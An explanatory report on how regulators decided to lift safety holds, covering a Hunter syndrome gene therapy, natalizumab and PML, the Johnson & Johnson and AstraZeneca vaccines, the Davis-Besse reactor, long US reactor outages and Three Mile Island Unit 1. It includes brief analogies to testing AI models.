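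The second hold may be much harder to end. Five of 32 is about one child in six, an alarming rate if the therapy caused the growths and they are dangerous. But doctors don't normally scan the spines of children with Hunter syndrome, so nobody knows how common such growths are without the therapy, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Places RGX-121 Gene Therapy for MPS II on Clinical Hold* (2026). Roberto Giugliani, a geneticist in Brazil whom the company quoted, thinks they may be part of the disease.

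Scanning untreated boys of a similar age could test this fairly quickly, though finding enough of them would not be easy. Only about 2,000 people worldwide have been diagnosed with Hunter syndrome, according to CGTLive's *FDA Places New Clinical Hold On RGX-121 for Hunter Syndrome* (2026). The doctors treating the five boys plan only to repeat their scans from time to time. If the growths are slow, it could take years to learn whether they are harmless, and the FDA's 30-day review period would not start until Regenxbio had an answer to submit. In August Simpson said the company needed longer-term follow-up, and it no longer expected to reapply for approval soon.

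## Rare harms in medicine: natalizumab and two Covid-19 vaccines

The absence of brain tumors in 32 children was weak evidence that Regenxbio's therapy was safe, because a rare harm can easily fail to appear in a small group. Rarer harms do not always lead to longer holds. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, stayed off the US market for 15 months over a brain infection that affected about one patient in 1,000. US authorities paused the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine for only ten days over blood clots that were roughly 500 times rarer. Measuring a rarer harm takes more people, but it need not take more time if millions have already had the product and the harm appears quickly.

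### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, because any higher risk would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients and no cases. For 1 in 1,000,000, they need about three million. If one case occurs, they need more patients, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

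The result is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If nobody is harmed in a trial of 3,000 people, the limit is the same whether the drug is harmless or harms one person in 5,000.

The rule assumes that the patients are independent tests of the drug. If all 3,000 received doses from one unusually clean batch, they may amount to little more than one test of that batch. The rule also assumes that somebody notices the harm, and that the study represents later use, including patients' ages, their other medicines and how long they take the drug. An AI developer could run a suspect model three million times fairly quickly, but the runs would not be independent tests if the prompts were nearly identical.

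### Three cases in about 3,000 patients

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the coating around nerve fibers. Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec and Elan sold as Tysabri, keeps immune cells from entering the brain from the blood. The FDA approved it in November 2004. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation by FDA officials Jones and Katz, reports that about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken the drug for a year or more by then, and that nobody had seen a case of PML, the infection that later halted its use.

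By the rule of three, seeing no cases in 1,100 patients could rule out only a risk above about 1 in 370. If the true risk was 1 in 1,000, there was a one-in-three chance of seeing no cases.

The infection, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), is caused by the JC virus, which most adults carry harmlessly. When immune defenses in the brain are weak, the virus can destroy the coating of nerve fibers, often killing or severely disabling the patient. Within weeks of approval, Biogen reported two cases in people who had taken natalizumab for more than two years along with interferon beta, another multiple sclerosis drug. One of them died. Doctors then identified a third case, also fatal, in a trial patient with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel.

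On February 28, 2005, the companies stopped selling natalizumab and the FDA put its trials on hold. Investigators then checked about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials for symptoms of PML and for signs of it on brain scans. They found no cases beyond the three already known, which gave an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000.

Doctors disagreed about how to interpret this in letters to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Tenser (2006), in *Natalizumab for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, pointed out that natalizumab had reduced the share of patients whose disease progressed by only 6 to 12 percentage points, and that this benefit had to be weighed against the risk of PML. The lower figure came from a trial in which every patient also took interferon, so 12 points is the fairer measure of the drug alone. At that rate, about 120 patients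 would avoid progression for every one who got PML. The drug also cut relapses by two thirds. These benefits seem to justify the risk for many patients, but much less so for somebody doing well on a safer drug.

Another neurologist, Douglas Jeffery, argued in a letter printed with Tenser's that the investigators' definition of PML was too narrow and that one missed case could substantially change the estimate. A fourth case would have raised it by a third, to about 1.3 per 1,000. The investigators replied that they had relied mainly on examinations and scans, which detect PML earlier than the laboratory test Jeffery was worried about. They could not rule out PML in one patient, but that patient's symptoms had started before treatment. Their answer was reasonable. The estimate did turn out to be too low, but for a different reason.

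### Back on sale, with every patient registered

The investigators did their analysis three to six months after patients stopped taking the drug. Biogen and Elan applied to return it to the market in September 2005, according to HealthDay's *U.S. Allows Withdrawn MS Drug to Return in Clinical Trial* (2006). The FDA lifted the hold on multiple sclerosis trials first, after 352 days, as the companies announced on February 15, 2006. An FDA advisory committee voted unanimously in March to let the drug back on sale, and the agency agreed on June 5, 462 days after the withdrawal. More than half of that time passed after the companies applied.

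Part of the later delay went on designing the conditions. The advisory committee wanted every patient registered and followed up, and Biogen responded with a program called TOUCH. The FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes its main terms:

- Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers may handle the drug, and only enrolled patients may receive it.
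- Patients have a brain scan before they start, so that doctors can later tell PML from multiple sclerosis.
- Doctors examine patients after three months, after six months and then every six months, and report to Biogen.

Before each monthly infusion, a nurse also has to go through a checklist of possible symptoms. If any answer is positive, the patient doesn't get the infusion unless the prescribing doctor allows it. If the center fails to return the checklist, Biogen normally stops sending the drug for that patient. The FDA told doctors to prescribe natalizumab without other drugs that affect the immune system, and mainly to patients whom other treatments had not helped.

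When a product returns under monitoring, the authority ends the hold before it can measure the harm precisely, and learns more from further use. For natalizumab there was no real alternative short of a permanent ban. To show that the risk was below 1 in 10,000, the FDA would have needed 30,000 patients without a case, and a longer hold would not have produced them because nobody was taking the drug during the hold. Biogen could have treated more people in trials alone, but TOUCH in effect enrolled every American patient in a study.

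The first results understated the risk. In August 2008, the FDA's *Historical Information on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006, updated later) reported that about 7,500 Americans had taken the drug for more than a year, with no new US cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 0.4 per 1,000 for that group. In 2009, Biogen's head of drug safety estimated the risk at about 0.12 per 1,000, according to Practical Neurology.

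By January 2012 doctors had reported 201 cases of PML among about 96,600 patients worldwide, or 2.1 per 1,000, which is 17 times Biogen's figure. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) gives a rate of 3.43 per 1,000 as of February 2024, which is above the top of the range from the original 3,000 patients. At that rate, about 35 patients avoided progression for each case of PML, rather than 120.

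The earlier estimates were calculated correctly, but from patients who did not represent later ones. The risk of PML rises steeply after two years of treatment, and in 2008 most patients had only recently started. Studying more patients in their first year could not have revealed the risk in the third year.

The 2008 update also reported two European patients who got PML while taking natalizumab alone. Avoiding other drugs that affected the immune system may have helped, but these cases showed that it did not always prevent the infection. It had been reasonable to hope it would, because every earlier multiple sclerosis patient with PML had been taking such a drug.

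### What the blood test changed

On January 20, 2012, almost seven years after the withdrawal, the FDA cleared a blood test for antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been exposed to it. Doctors could now combine the result with two risk factors that the follow-up of patients had revealed, the length of treatment and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. The FDA (2012) added these estimates for patients who test positive to the drug's label:

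| Time on natalizumab | No earlier immunosuppressant | Earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 |
| 25–48 months | 4 per 1,000 | 11 per 1,000 |

About 45% of patients test negative for the antibodies. Glenn and colleagues collected later estimates of risk, which range from 1 in 10,000 for these patients to 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels after two to four years of treatment. Few patients therefore had a risk close to the 1 in 1,000 average that the FDA used in 2006. The test let doctors keep low-risk patients on natalizumab and move many of the others to different drugs before their third year of treatment.

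Doctors usually repeat a negative test every six months because the result can be wrong or can change. The test misses about 3% of people who have antibodies, and in one study about 11% of patients who tested negative before treatment tested positive during it.

The test seems to have prevented cases, though the evidence is observational. *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy Incidence and Risk Stratification Among Natalizumab Users in France* (2020) followed 6,318 patients in a French registry. The rate of PML rose by 45% a year until 2013, when France introduced new recommendations for reducing the risk, and then fell by 23% a year until 2016. Doctors also had newer drugs to switch patients to by then, which may explain part of the fall. In the United States the rate rose until 2015 and then levelled off, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated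 with Tysabri* (2024).

TOUCH had been running for nine years by 2015, so registration and checklists did not stop the rise by themselves. Jones and Katz ended their presentation on the program by asking, "Does it really help?" TOUCH probably helped doctors catch some infections earlier, and patients whose PML is found before symptoms appear do better. Its larger benefit was that it counted both cases and people treated, so the FDA could work out who was most at risk.

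If the FDA had waited for the blood test, natalizumab would have stayed off the market for almost seven years, and the test might never have come. To show that it predicted PML, researchers needed blood taken from patients before they fell ill. They eventually had samples from 54 such patients, all of whom tested positive. Nearly all of them must have taken natalizumab after it returned. This knowledge came from some of the 201 people who had developed PML by early 2012. They suffered terribly, and they had accepted a risk that their doctors were understating. That is a good reason to tell patients about the uncertainty as well as the estimate, but a hold could not have removed the uncertainty.

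### What ten days could establish

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine raised the opposite problem, a harm too rare for an ordinary trial to measure. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause after six women aged 18 to 48 developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that form clots. By then, people had received more than 6.8 million doses. States and pharmacies followed the recommendation, though it was not binding.

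Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, gave a practical reason for pausing the vaccine immediately. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous in these patients. The pause gave the agencies time to warn doctors about the symptoms and the right treatment, which they could do without further research.

The agencies also looked for more cases, and by April 23 they had confirmed 15 among 7.98 million doses. The reported rate had more than doubled in ten days, from 0.9 to 1.9 per million, partly because doctors now knew what to look for and partly because the agencies had started counting clots elsewhere in the body. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports a rate of 7.0 per million doses in women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million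 in older women. Three of the 15 patients had died and four were still in intensive care.

No cases were reported among men outside the trials. The published rates imply that men had received about 3.9 million doses, so the rule of three would put their risk below about 0.8 per million. But that limit holds only if doctors reported every case. It also leaves out a man who developed the same kind of clot during the vaccine's main trial.

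The CDC's advisers estimated that resuming the vaccine for all adults, at half the earlier pace, would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid-19 deaths over six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. They voted 10–4 to resume, and the agencies lifted the pause the same day with a new warning about clots. As with the 787's batteries, the authorities made their decision without fully understanding the cause. They had no equivalent of the 787's steel box to contain the harm, so they relied on their judgment that the vaccine's benefit was larger.

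A much longer pause would have revealed little more. The clots had appeared six to 15 days after vaccination, so almost everyone vaccinated before April 13 would be past the danger period by the end of the month. Waiting a few more weeks would have caught late reports, but with nobody receiving the vaccine there would have been no new cases. The delay also did harm. The advisers' model implies that about 60 to 150 of every million people who missed this vaccine and got no other would die. Many people could get a different vaccine, so the actual harm from the ten-day pause was probably much smaller.

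The decision was hardest to justify for younger women. The advisers expected every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49 to prevent six Covid-19 deaths over the following month and to cause seven clotting cases, one or two of them probably fatal. They were comparing the vaccine with no vaccine at all. A woman who could get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine instead had much less reason to accept the risk, because nobody had reported such clots after either.

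The four dissenters wanted a stronger warning for this group. The majority worried that limits by age or sex would complicate vaccination and leave out people who would struggle to return for a second dose. But the committee could have met most of that objection by advising women under 50 to choose another vaccine where they could get one, without banning this one.

Oliver (2021) told the CDC's advisers in December that the count had reached 54 cases, or 3.83 per million doses, by the end of August. Nine people had died by early December. The advisers then recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's for all adults. On May 5, 2022, the FDA limited the Johnson & Johnson vaccine to adults who could not get another Covid-19 vaccine for practical or medical reasons, or who would otherwise refuse vaccination.

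The ten-day review had got the main facts right, including who was most at risk, but its estimate of the overall rate was half the later one. The alternatives had also become easier to get, so there was less benefit to weigh against the risk of clots. A release decision that rests on a comparison with other products can go out of date even if the product doesn't change.

### One illness and two holds

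On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford paused vaccination in all their vaccine trials because one British volunteer had developed symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The British trials resumed on September 12, after six days. The FDA did not let the American trial resume until October 23, after 47 days.

Both regulators were reviewing the same patient's illness, but they began in different positions. Britain's regulator already oversaw the trial in which the illness occurred, and an independent safety committee there could quickly look at the patient's records. The American trial had only just begun. The FDA reviewed safety data from AstraZeneca's trials around the world, and reportedly from earlier trials of similar Oxford vaccines. Its 30-day review period may explain some of the difference in timing, but AstraZeneca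 has not published the dates when it answered the agency's questions.

Neither review could prove that the vaccine was harmless. Transverse myelitis is rare, but in a trial with thousands of volunteers, somebody is likely to develop some rare and serious illness by chance. Doctors can look for another explanation, such as an infection or an earlier undiagnosed disease, and check whether other volunteers have similar symptoms. After that, they can learn little more from one patient, and the regulator has to decide whether to let the trial continue and watch for a second case.

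Britain took that decision in less than a week. The FDA's longer review was more thorough. It also let the agency, perhaps without planning to, see whether volunteers fell ill in Britain, Brazil and South Africa, where vaccinations had resumed while the American trial was stopped. If every country had waited 47 days, the FDA would have had far fewer new volunteers to observe.

Both reviews focused on neurological illness, but the vaccine was later restricted because of a different harm. In spring 2021 European doctors found that AstraZeneca's vaccine could cause the same combination of clots and low platelets as Johnson & Johnson's, in about ten of every million people vaccinated. To have a 95% chance of seeing one case, AstraZeneca would have needed to vaccinate about 300,000 volunteers. Its trials had about 18,000 volunteers when they resumed in September 2020, and some of them had received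 a comparison vaccine.

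## Davis-Besse and the 51 US reactor shutdowns of a year or more

The FDA's review of AstraZeneca's vaccine in 2020 started with one patient's illness and mostly looked for more cases like it. In 2002 the NRC started with a hole in the lid of one reactor, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and ended up examining the plant's pumps, its record-keeping and the attitudes of its managers. The owner, FirstEnergy, shut the reactor down on February 16, 2002 for refueling and an inspection. The NRC approved a restart on March 8, 2004, 751 days later, so the shutdown lasted more than four months longer than the 737 MAX grounding. (The count is 726 days from March 13, 2002, when the NRC made its approval a condition of restarting.)

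FirstEnergy had a new lid in place by the end of November 2002. It spent the remaining 15 months of the shutdown fixing faults elsewhere in the plant and convincing the NRC that it could find its own mistakes. In a survey of 51 US outages of a year or more, most also involved many accumulated faults, and these typically lasted about twice as long as outages to repair or replace one major part.

### How acid ate through six inches of steel

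The lid was a steel cap 18 feet across, bolted to the top of the vessel that holds the nuclear fuel. The water that cools the fuel contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, and is under a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, pass through the lid, most of them for the control rods that slow or stop the reaction. The investigative arm of Congress, in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), and the NRC (2003), in an update for local residents, explained what happened:

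1. Five nozzles cracked, and in three of them the cracks went all the way through.
2. Cooling water leaked out. It usually turns to steam and leaves dry boric acid behind, which does not corrode steel. Beside one nozzle, some of the acid evidently stayed wet.
3. Wet boric acid eats carbon steel quickly. Over at least four years it made a cavity about four inches by five, right through the six-inch lid.
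4. Only the stainless steel lining was left. It was less than a third of an inch thick, and nobody had designed it to hold back the pressure. It had started to bulge and crack.

If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and only the emergency systems could have prevented a meltdown. The NRC later estimated that the lining would have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

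The leak left many traces. Before 1998 the air coolers in the reactor building had seldom needed cleaning, but workers cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, and FirstEnergy came to treat this as a routine job. The radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. The plant was also losing more water than before, but the rate stayed well under the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, so the agency did not pursue it very hard.

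A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector photographs of rust-colored acid on the reactor lid. The inspector did not remember them, and told GAO he would not have thought them significant anyway. The NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions.

### The postponed inspection

In early 2001, staff at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found nozzles with cracks running around the tube instead of along it. Such cracks can make a nozzle snap off. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy would have had to shut Davis-Besse down to do the inspection. The company argued that the reactor was safe and asked to wait until its planned refueling at the end of March 2002.

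The NRC drafted an order to shut the reactor down by the end of December, then accepted a compromise date of February 16. In 28 years the NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after finding control room staff asleep there in 1987.

GAO found that the NRC had no guidance for such a decision and had instead used its rules for changing a plant's license. GAO's consultants said the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting. Even the NRC's own estimate exceeded the level it normally accepted. The NRC replied that it had enough guidance and that it has to rely on owners for complete and accurate information.

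The NRC did not know about the corrosion, so its defense has some merit. But it was already worried about cracked nozzles and had estimated that the risk was too high. The compromise added 47 days of operation. If the NRC had accepted FirstEnergy's date, the reactor would have run for another six weeks on a lining that might have lasted only two months.

### Restart dates that kept slipping

FirstEnergy at first wanted to repair the hole. The NRC told the company that replacing the lid would be a "cleaner path", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Replacement head is located for Davis Besse*. The Midland plant in Michigan, which its owner had stopped building in 1984, had a suitable lid. FirstEnergy bought the lid within a few months, and workers had to cut an opening in the reactor's containment building to get it inside.

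The company's forecasts, as reported by ENR's *Davis-Besse Nuke to Get New Reactor Head* and in several stories by Nuclear Engineering International, were all too optimistic:

| When FirstEnergy made the forecast | Expected restart |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | 60 to 90 days after the end of March |
| Mid-2002 | Fourth quarter of 2002 |
| Later in 2002 | Early 2003 |
| Early 2003 | April 2003 |
| November 2003 | As soon as the NRC approved |

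The first forecast was that the repair would add two or three months to an ordinary refueling, but it took more than 23 months. The forecast may have been reasonable for repairing a hole in the reactor's lid. But by March 2004 the shutdown had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, of which only $47 million was for the new lid. More than half was spent on electricity to replace what the reactor would have produced.

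One of the worst other faults was in the emergency cooling system. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the water collects in a pit at the bottom of the building, called the sump, and pumps send it back to the fuel. At Davis-Besse, loose coatings and other debris could have clogged the strainer over the sump, and debris could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. The plant would have needed this equipment if the lining had burst, so the two faults together were much more dangerous than either alone.

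In February 2003 the NRC described a larger strainer as a voluntary improvement by FirstEnergy. By October the agency had rated the sump problem yellow, the second most serious of its four grades, according to a briefing book the NRC (2004) prepared for its managers. It had rated the damage to the lid red, the most serious. As with the 737 MAX's flight computers, reviewers looking into one failure had found another that could have contributed to a disaster.

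Stains under the reactor vessel might have meant that it was leaking at the bottom too. FirstEnergy's contractor compared the stains chemically with the corrosion from the lid, but the results were inconclusive, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2002). The NRC closed the question only after FirstEnergy had tested the cooling system at full operating pressure in September 2003.

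### The panel and its checklist

In the spring of 2002, the NRC put Davis-Besse into Chapter 0350, its special process for troubled plants. It created an oversight panel of eight NRC managers and staff from headquarters, the regional office and the plant. The panel issued its restart checklist on August 16, six months after the shutdown, and revised it three times as inspectors found more problems.

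The final version is in the NRC's *EA-03-214* (2004), the letter that approved the restart. Only nine of its 31 items concern the damaged lid or its replacement. Others cover the sump, the pumps, radiation protection, the accuracy of what the company told the NRC, and whether the operators were ready to run a reactor again. Nine deal with whole programs, such as the corrective action program, which is supposed to ensure that staff report faults and someone fixes them.

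The revisions to the checklist must have frustrated FirstEnergy, but the alternative was to ignore whatever inspectors found after August 2002. The NRC was much more open than the FAA. It held over 70 public meetings about Davis-Besse, and the panel usually met the public near the plant in both the afternoon and the evening.

### Had the managers changed?

FirstEnergy sent the NRC its explanation of the corrosion 43 days after finding the cavity. The NRC called the explanation "plausible" but not definitive, because the physical evidence was too limited to establish the exact sequence or speed of the damage. It still considered the explanation good enough for the plant to use a new lid. The FAA had to accept far more uncertainty about the 787's batteries.

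It took much longer to explain why nobody had stopped the corrosion. In August 2002 FirstEnergy concluded that managers had put production first and done the minimum that the rules required. The NRC replied in February 2003 that the analysis was too narrow because it included too little about the engineers and company headquarters. FirstEnergy eventually produced seven studies of its management, and the NRC accepted them in July 2003, 16 months after the hole was discovered.

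The NRC then had to judge whether the managers and staff had changed, which is much harder than testing a weld. FirstEnergy hired a consultant to study the plant's safety culture, meaning how seriously its people took safety. The NRC sent its own team of seven, including two outside consultants, according to its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Damage* (2003). Surveys and interviews are fairly weak evidence, because employees who want their plant to reopen know which answers will help.

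On November 23, 2003, FirstEnergy told the NRC that Davis-Besse and its staff were ready except for a few remaining jobs, and asked for permission to restart. The NRC scheduled a meeting for December 18. Before then, equipment and operating problems emerged, and NRC inspectors found others that the company had missed. The NRC delayed the meeting and called the problems "additional evidence of inadequate self-assessment".

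FirstEnergy missed a hole in its reactor for years and then wrongly judged that it was ready to restart, so the NRC had good reason to trust its own inspections over the company's opinion. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it overlooked signs of misalignment and then announced that it had fixed the model.

FirstEnergy changed some managers and corrected the problems, and the NRC's inspectors were satisfied when they returned in February 2004. The approval came 106 days after the company first said it was ready. But the NRC did not claim the culture was fully repaired. It ordered outside experts to assess the plant every year for five years and continued extra inspections through 2009, according to an NRC fact sheet.

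Some people thought FirstEnergy should not be allowed to run the reactor again, including Dennis Kucinich, a congressman from Cleveland, who petitioned the NRC in February 2003 to revoke the plant's license. When the NRC approved the restart, a federal investigation into possible wrongdoing was still open, and the agency had already found that some of the company's letters and records were inaccurate or incomplete. The NRC had reviewed the investigators' results and decided that they did not require immediate action. That decision was risky because the company's information had been unreliable, though the NRC had by then spent two years checking the plant for itself. FirstEnergy later paid more than $5 million in NRC fines, a record, and $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

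### Fifty-one long outages

An outage is any period in which a reactor supplies no power. In *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2006) listed every US outage of at least a year that he could find. The group has long criticized nuclear safety regulation, and David Lochbaum was a nuclear engineer with nearly 20 years in the industry. He had expected about two dozen cases but found 51, at 41 of the 130 power reactors ever licensed.

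Lochbaum sorted the outages into three types. Damage recovery follows an accident, such as the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Component work means repairing or replacing a major worn part. A safety restoration outage corrects dozens or even hundreds of faults that have built up over time, along with the management failures behind them. These are the median lengths, calculated from the outages in his table:

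| Type of outage | Number | Median length | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety restoration | 36 | 2.3 years | 1.0 to more than 21 years |
| Component work | 11 | 1.2 years | 1.0 to 1.8 years |
| Damage recovery | 4 | 1.5 years | 1.1 to 3.8 years |
| All | 51 | 1.8 years | 1.0 to more than 21 years |

Two thirds of the safety restoration outages lasted longer than the longest outage for component work. Davis-Besse's 2.1-year outage was slightly shorter than the median for safety restoration. It was the plant's second outage of this type, after one that lasted a year and a half, from June 1985 to December 1986.

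The difference makes sense because a company replacing a worn part knows what it has to do and can plan the work from the start, while in a safety restoration outage it first has to find the faults. The people looking for them may be the ones who missed them before. The main job may not be repairing equipment. The NRC shut Peach Bottom because operators were sleeping on duty, and its two reactors stayed off for 2.1 and 2.7 years.

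### What the medians can't tell us

Lochbaum counted only shutdowns of a year or more, so these lengths are not typical of reactor outages. Refueling outages averaged 34 days in the first seven months of 2024, according to EIA's *U.S. summer nuclear outages declined in 2024, returning to 2022 levels* (2024). There were also 39 unplanned outages by late October that year, and the longest, after a transformer fire, lasted 59 days.

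The cutoff probably distorts the figure for component work most. Seven of those 11 outages lasted between 1.0 and 1.2 years, so many more presumably ended just before the one-year mark. The medians are more useful for a reactor that has already been off for a year. Half of the safety restoration outages that reached a year lasted at least another 1.3 years.

Lochbaum also counted only reactors that restarted, except for Browns Ferry Unit 1, which had been shut since 1985. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, planned to restart it in 2007 and did. The table omits reactors that closed for good during a long outage, so it makes recovery look more certain than it was.

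The 36 safety restoration outages are also not all independent, because some involved reactors at the same plant, which often shut down together. Counting each group of reactors that shut down together as one case leaves about 25. Three Mile Island Unit 1 is unusual among the 36 because it stayed shut after an accident at the reactor next door.

The categories are a bigger difficulty, because Lochbaum assigned them in hindsight. A long shutdown gives inspectors more time to find faults, so it is more likely to look like a case of general neglect. If Davis-Besse had restarted in the summer of 2002 with a repaired lid, it would not have been in the table, and people might have remembered it as a plant with one bad part, even though the sump would have been just as faulty. Some of the gap between 1.2 and 2.3 years may reflect how hard people looked for faults.

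### Whose failure was a long outage?

Lochbaum argued that a year-long outage is evidence that the NRC let safety decline too far before acting. He credited the agency with nearly eliminating long outages for damage and component work, and acknowledged that none of the 51 had physically harmed the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' online summary of *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope* (2006) went further, blaming every outage on violations of federal rules and on the NRC's failure to detect them, which is hard to believe of all 11 outages for worn parts.

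The NRC had already rejected a similar criticism from GAO, which wanted it to watch for early signs that an owner's performance was getting worse. The agency said this would involve it in how companies run their plants, which is not a regulator's job. GAO replied that the NRC could analyze the warning signs without telling anyone how to manage a plant. GAO was right, since asking why the coolers at Davis-Besse needed cleaning 28 times would not have required the NRC to manage the plant.

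Safety restoration outages became less common after the mid-1990s, although Lochbaum wrote that they were "booming". His own table lists 17 that began between 1986 and 1995 and nine that began in the next ten years. Only Davis-Besse's began after 1997. Their share of long outages rose to 100% because the other types had disappeared.

A long outage also shows that someone eventually refused to let the reactor run with its faults. If the NRC had approved a quick repair at Davis-Besse in 2002, the plant's record would have looked better, but the plant would have been more dangerous.

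### North Anna and San Onofre

The NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0375* (2025) is a separate procedure for long shutdowns that do not result from poor performance. The agency introduced it in 2011 as Chapter 0351, then renumbered it because people were associating the plants it covered with the troubled ones under Chapter 0350. Managers deciding whether to use it still have to consider how much the owner has left to discover.

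On August 23, 2011, an earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia harder than its design allowed for, and both reactors shut down automatically. The cause was obvious, so nobody needed to investigate the managers to explain it. The owner, Dominion, had to show that the shaking had not damaged anything needed for safe operation, which engineers could check directly by inspecting and testing the equipment. The NRC approved the restart on November 11, after 80 days, with longer-term work on the plant's earthquake risk still to be done.

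San Onofre in California shows that a fault in one kind of part can still close a plant permanently. In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of Unit 3's steam generators, which use heat from the reactor to make steam. The generators were only about a year old. Inspectors found that tubes had been vibrating and wearing against one another. Unit 2, which was already shut down for refueling, had new generators of much the same design, and some of its tubes were worn too.

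The owner, Southern California Edison, proposed running Unit 2 at 70% power for five months and then inspecting it again. Lower power would reduce the vibration but not correct the design. The NRC had still not decided on the proposal in June 2013, when Edison retired both reactors, 16 months after the leak. Lochbaum's survey came out too early to include them, and it would have excluded them anyway because it counted only reactors that restarted.

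Engineers understood the fault at San Onofre better than the NRC understood exactly how the corrosion at Davis-Besse progressed. But FirstEnergy could buy an unused reactor lid for Davis-Besse from an abandoned plant in the next state, while Edison would have needed years to get another set of steam generators designed and built for San Onofre.

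## Reactors held after an accident elsewhere: Three Mile Island Unit 1 and Japan

The two San Onofre reactors had steam generators of nearly the same design, so a leak in one was a good reason to keep both shut. Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania stayed shut for 6.6 years, although nothing in it had failed when the hold began. Its owner, Metropolitan Edison, had stopped it for refueling in February 1979, a few weeks before part of the fuel melted in Unit 2 next door. After the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan kept nearly all its undamaged reactors shut, and most of them have not restarted.

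These delays were only partly due to equipment. Regulators also had to decide whether they could believe the companies that ran the reactors, and what to do when nobody could prove a reactor either safe or dangerous.

### Six years instead of one

On July 2, 1979, the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut because the agency lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company could run the reactor safely. It appointed a licensing board of one lawyer and two scientists to hold public hearings. The NRC had expected 60 days of hearings and a decision within 11 months, according to *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (Stapleton, 1985), the opinion of the federal appeals court that reviewed the restart. The board held 155 days of hearings, and the record grew to more than 100,000 pages. The NRC gave permission to restart on May 29, 1985, 2,158 days after its order.

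The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which announced that decision, and the opinions printed with it supply most of the history. Several causes of delay overlapped:

| Cause of delay | Approximate dates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Design changes and emergency plans | 1979 to May 1985 | The board approved them in December 1981, and NRC staff certified the last equipment in 1985 |
| Doubts about the owner's honesty | 1981 to May 1985 | The NRC accepted a new operating company |
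| Damaged steam generators | 1981 to late 1984 | The board approved the repairs |
| Lawsuit over psychological stress | January 1982 to April 1983 | The Supreme Court ruled for the NRC |
| Appeals against the restart | June to October 1985 | The Supreme Court refused to block it |

The steam generators were in good condition when the hold began. In 1981 a corrosive chemical got into the cooling water and badly damaged them, and the repairs were slow because nobody had done any quite like them before. Even if the NRC had trusted the owner completely, Unit 1 could not have run in 1982 or 1983. But if the hearings had finished on time, the reactor might have been running by late 1980, and the damage might never have happened.

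The lawsuit probably didn't delay the restart. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *Legal History of Three Mile Island*, a chronology by a local group that opposed the restart, an appeals court barred the NRC from restarting Unit 1 until it had studied the psychological stress on people nearby. The steam generators still weren't ready when the Supreme Court overturned that ruling.

If we assign each period to whatever was holding up the restart at the time, the hearings account for roughly the first two and a half years and the steam generators for most of the next three. Doubts about honesty then added about half a year, and the final appeals another four months. This breakdown understates the honesty problem, which lasted almost four years and would probably have been the main cause of delay for most of that time if the steam generators had stayed intact.

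### Cheating, false records and a guilty plea

In the summer of 1981, the licensing board was about to rule that the company's management was good enough when NRC staff reported that two senior reactor operators had allegedly cheated on their federal licensing exams. The board reopened the hearings and found more cheating. The NRC's internal paper *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating* says the board's main conclusion was that "the integrity of the training and testing program failed". The board still favored a restart, with extra conditions on training.

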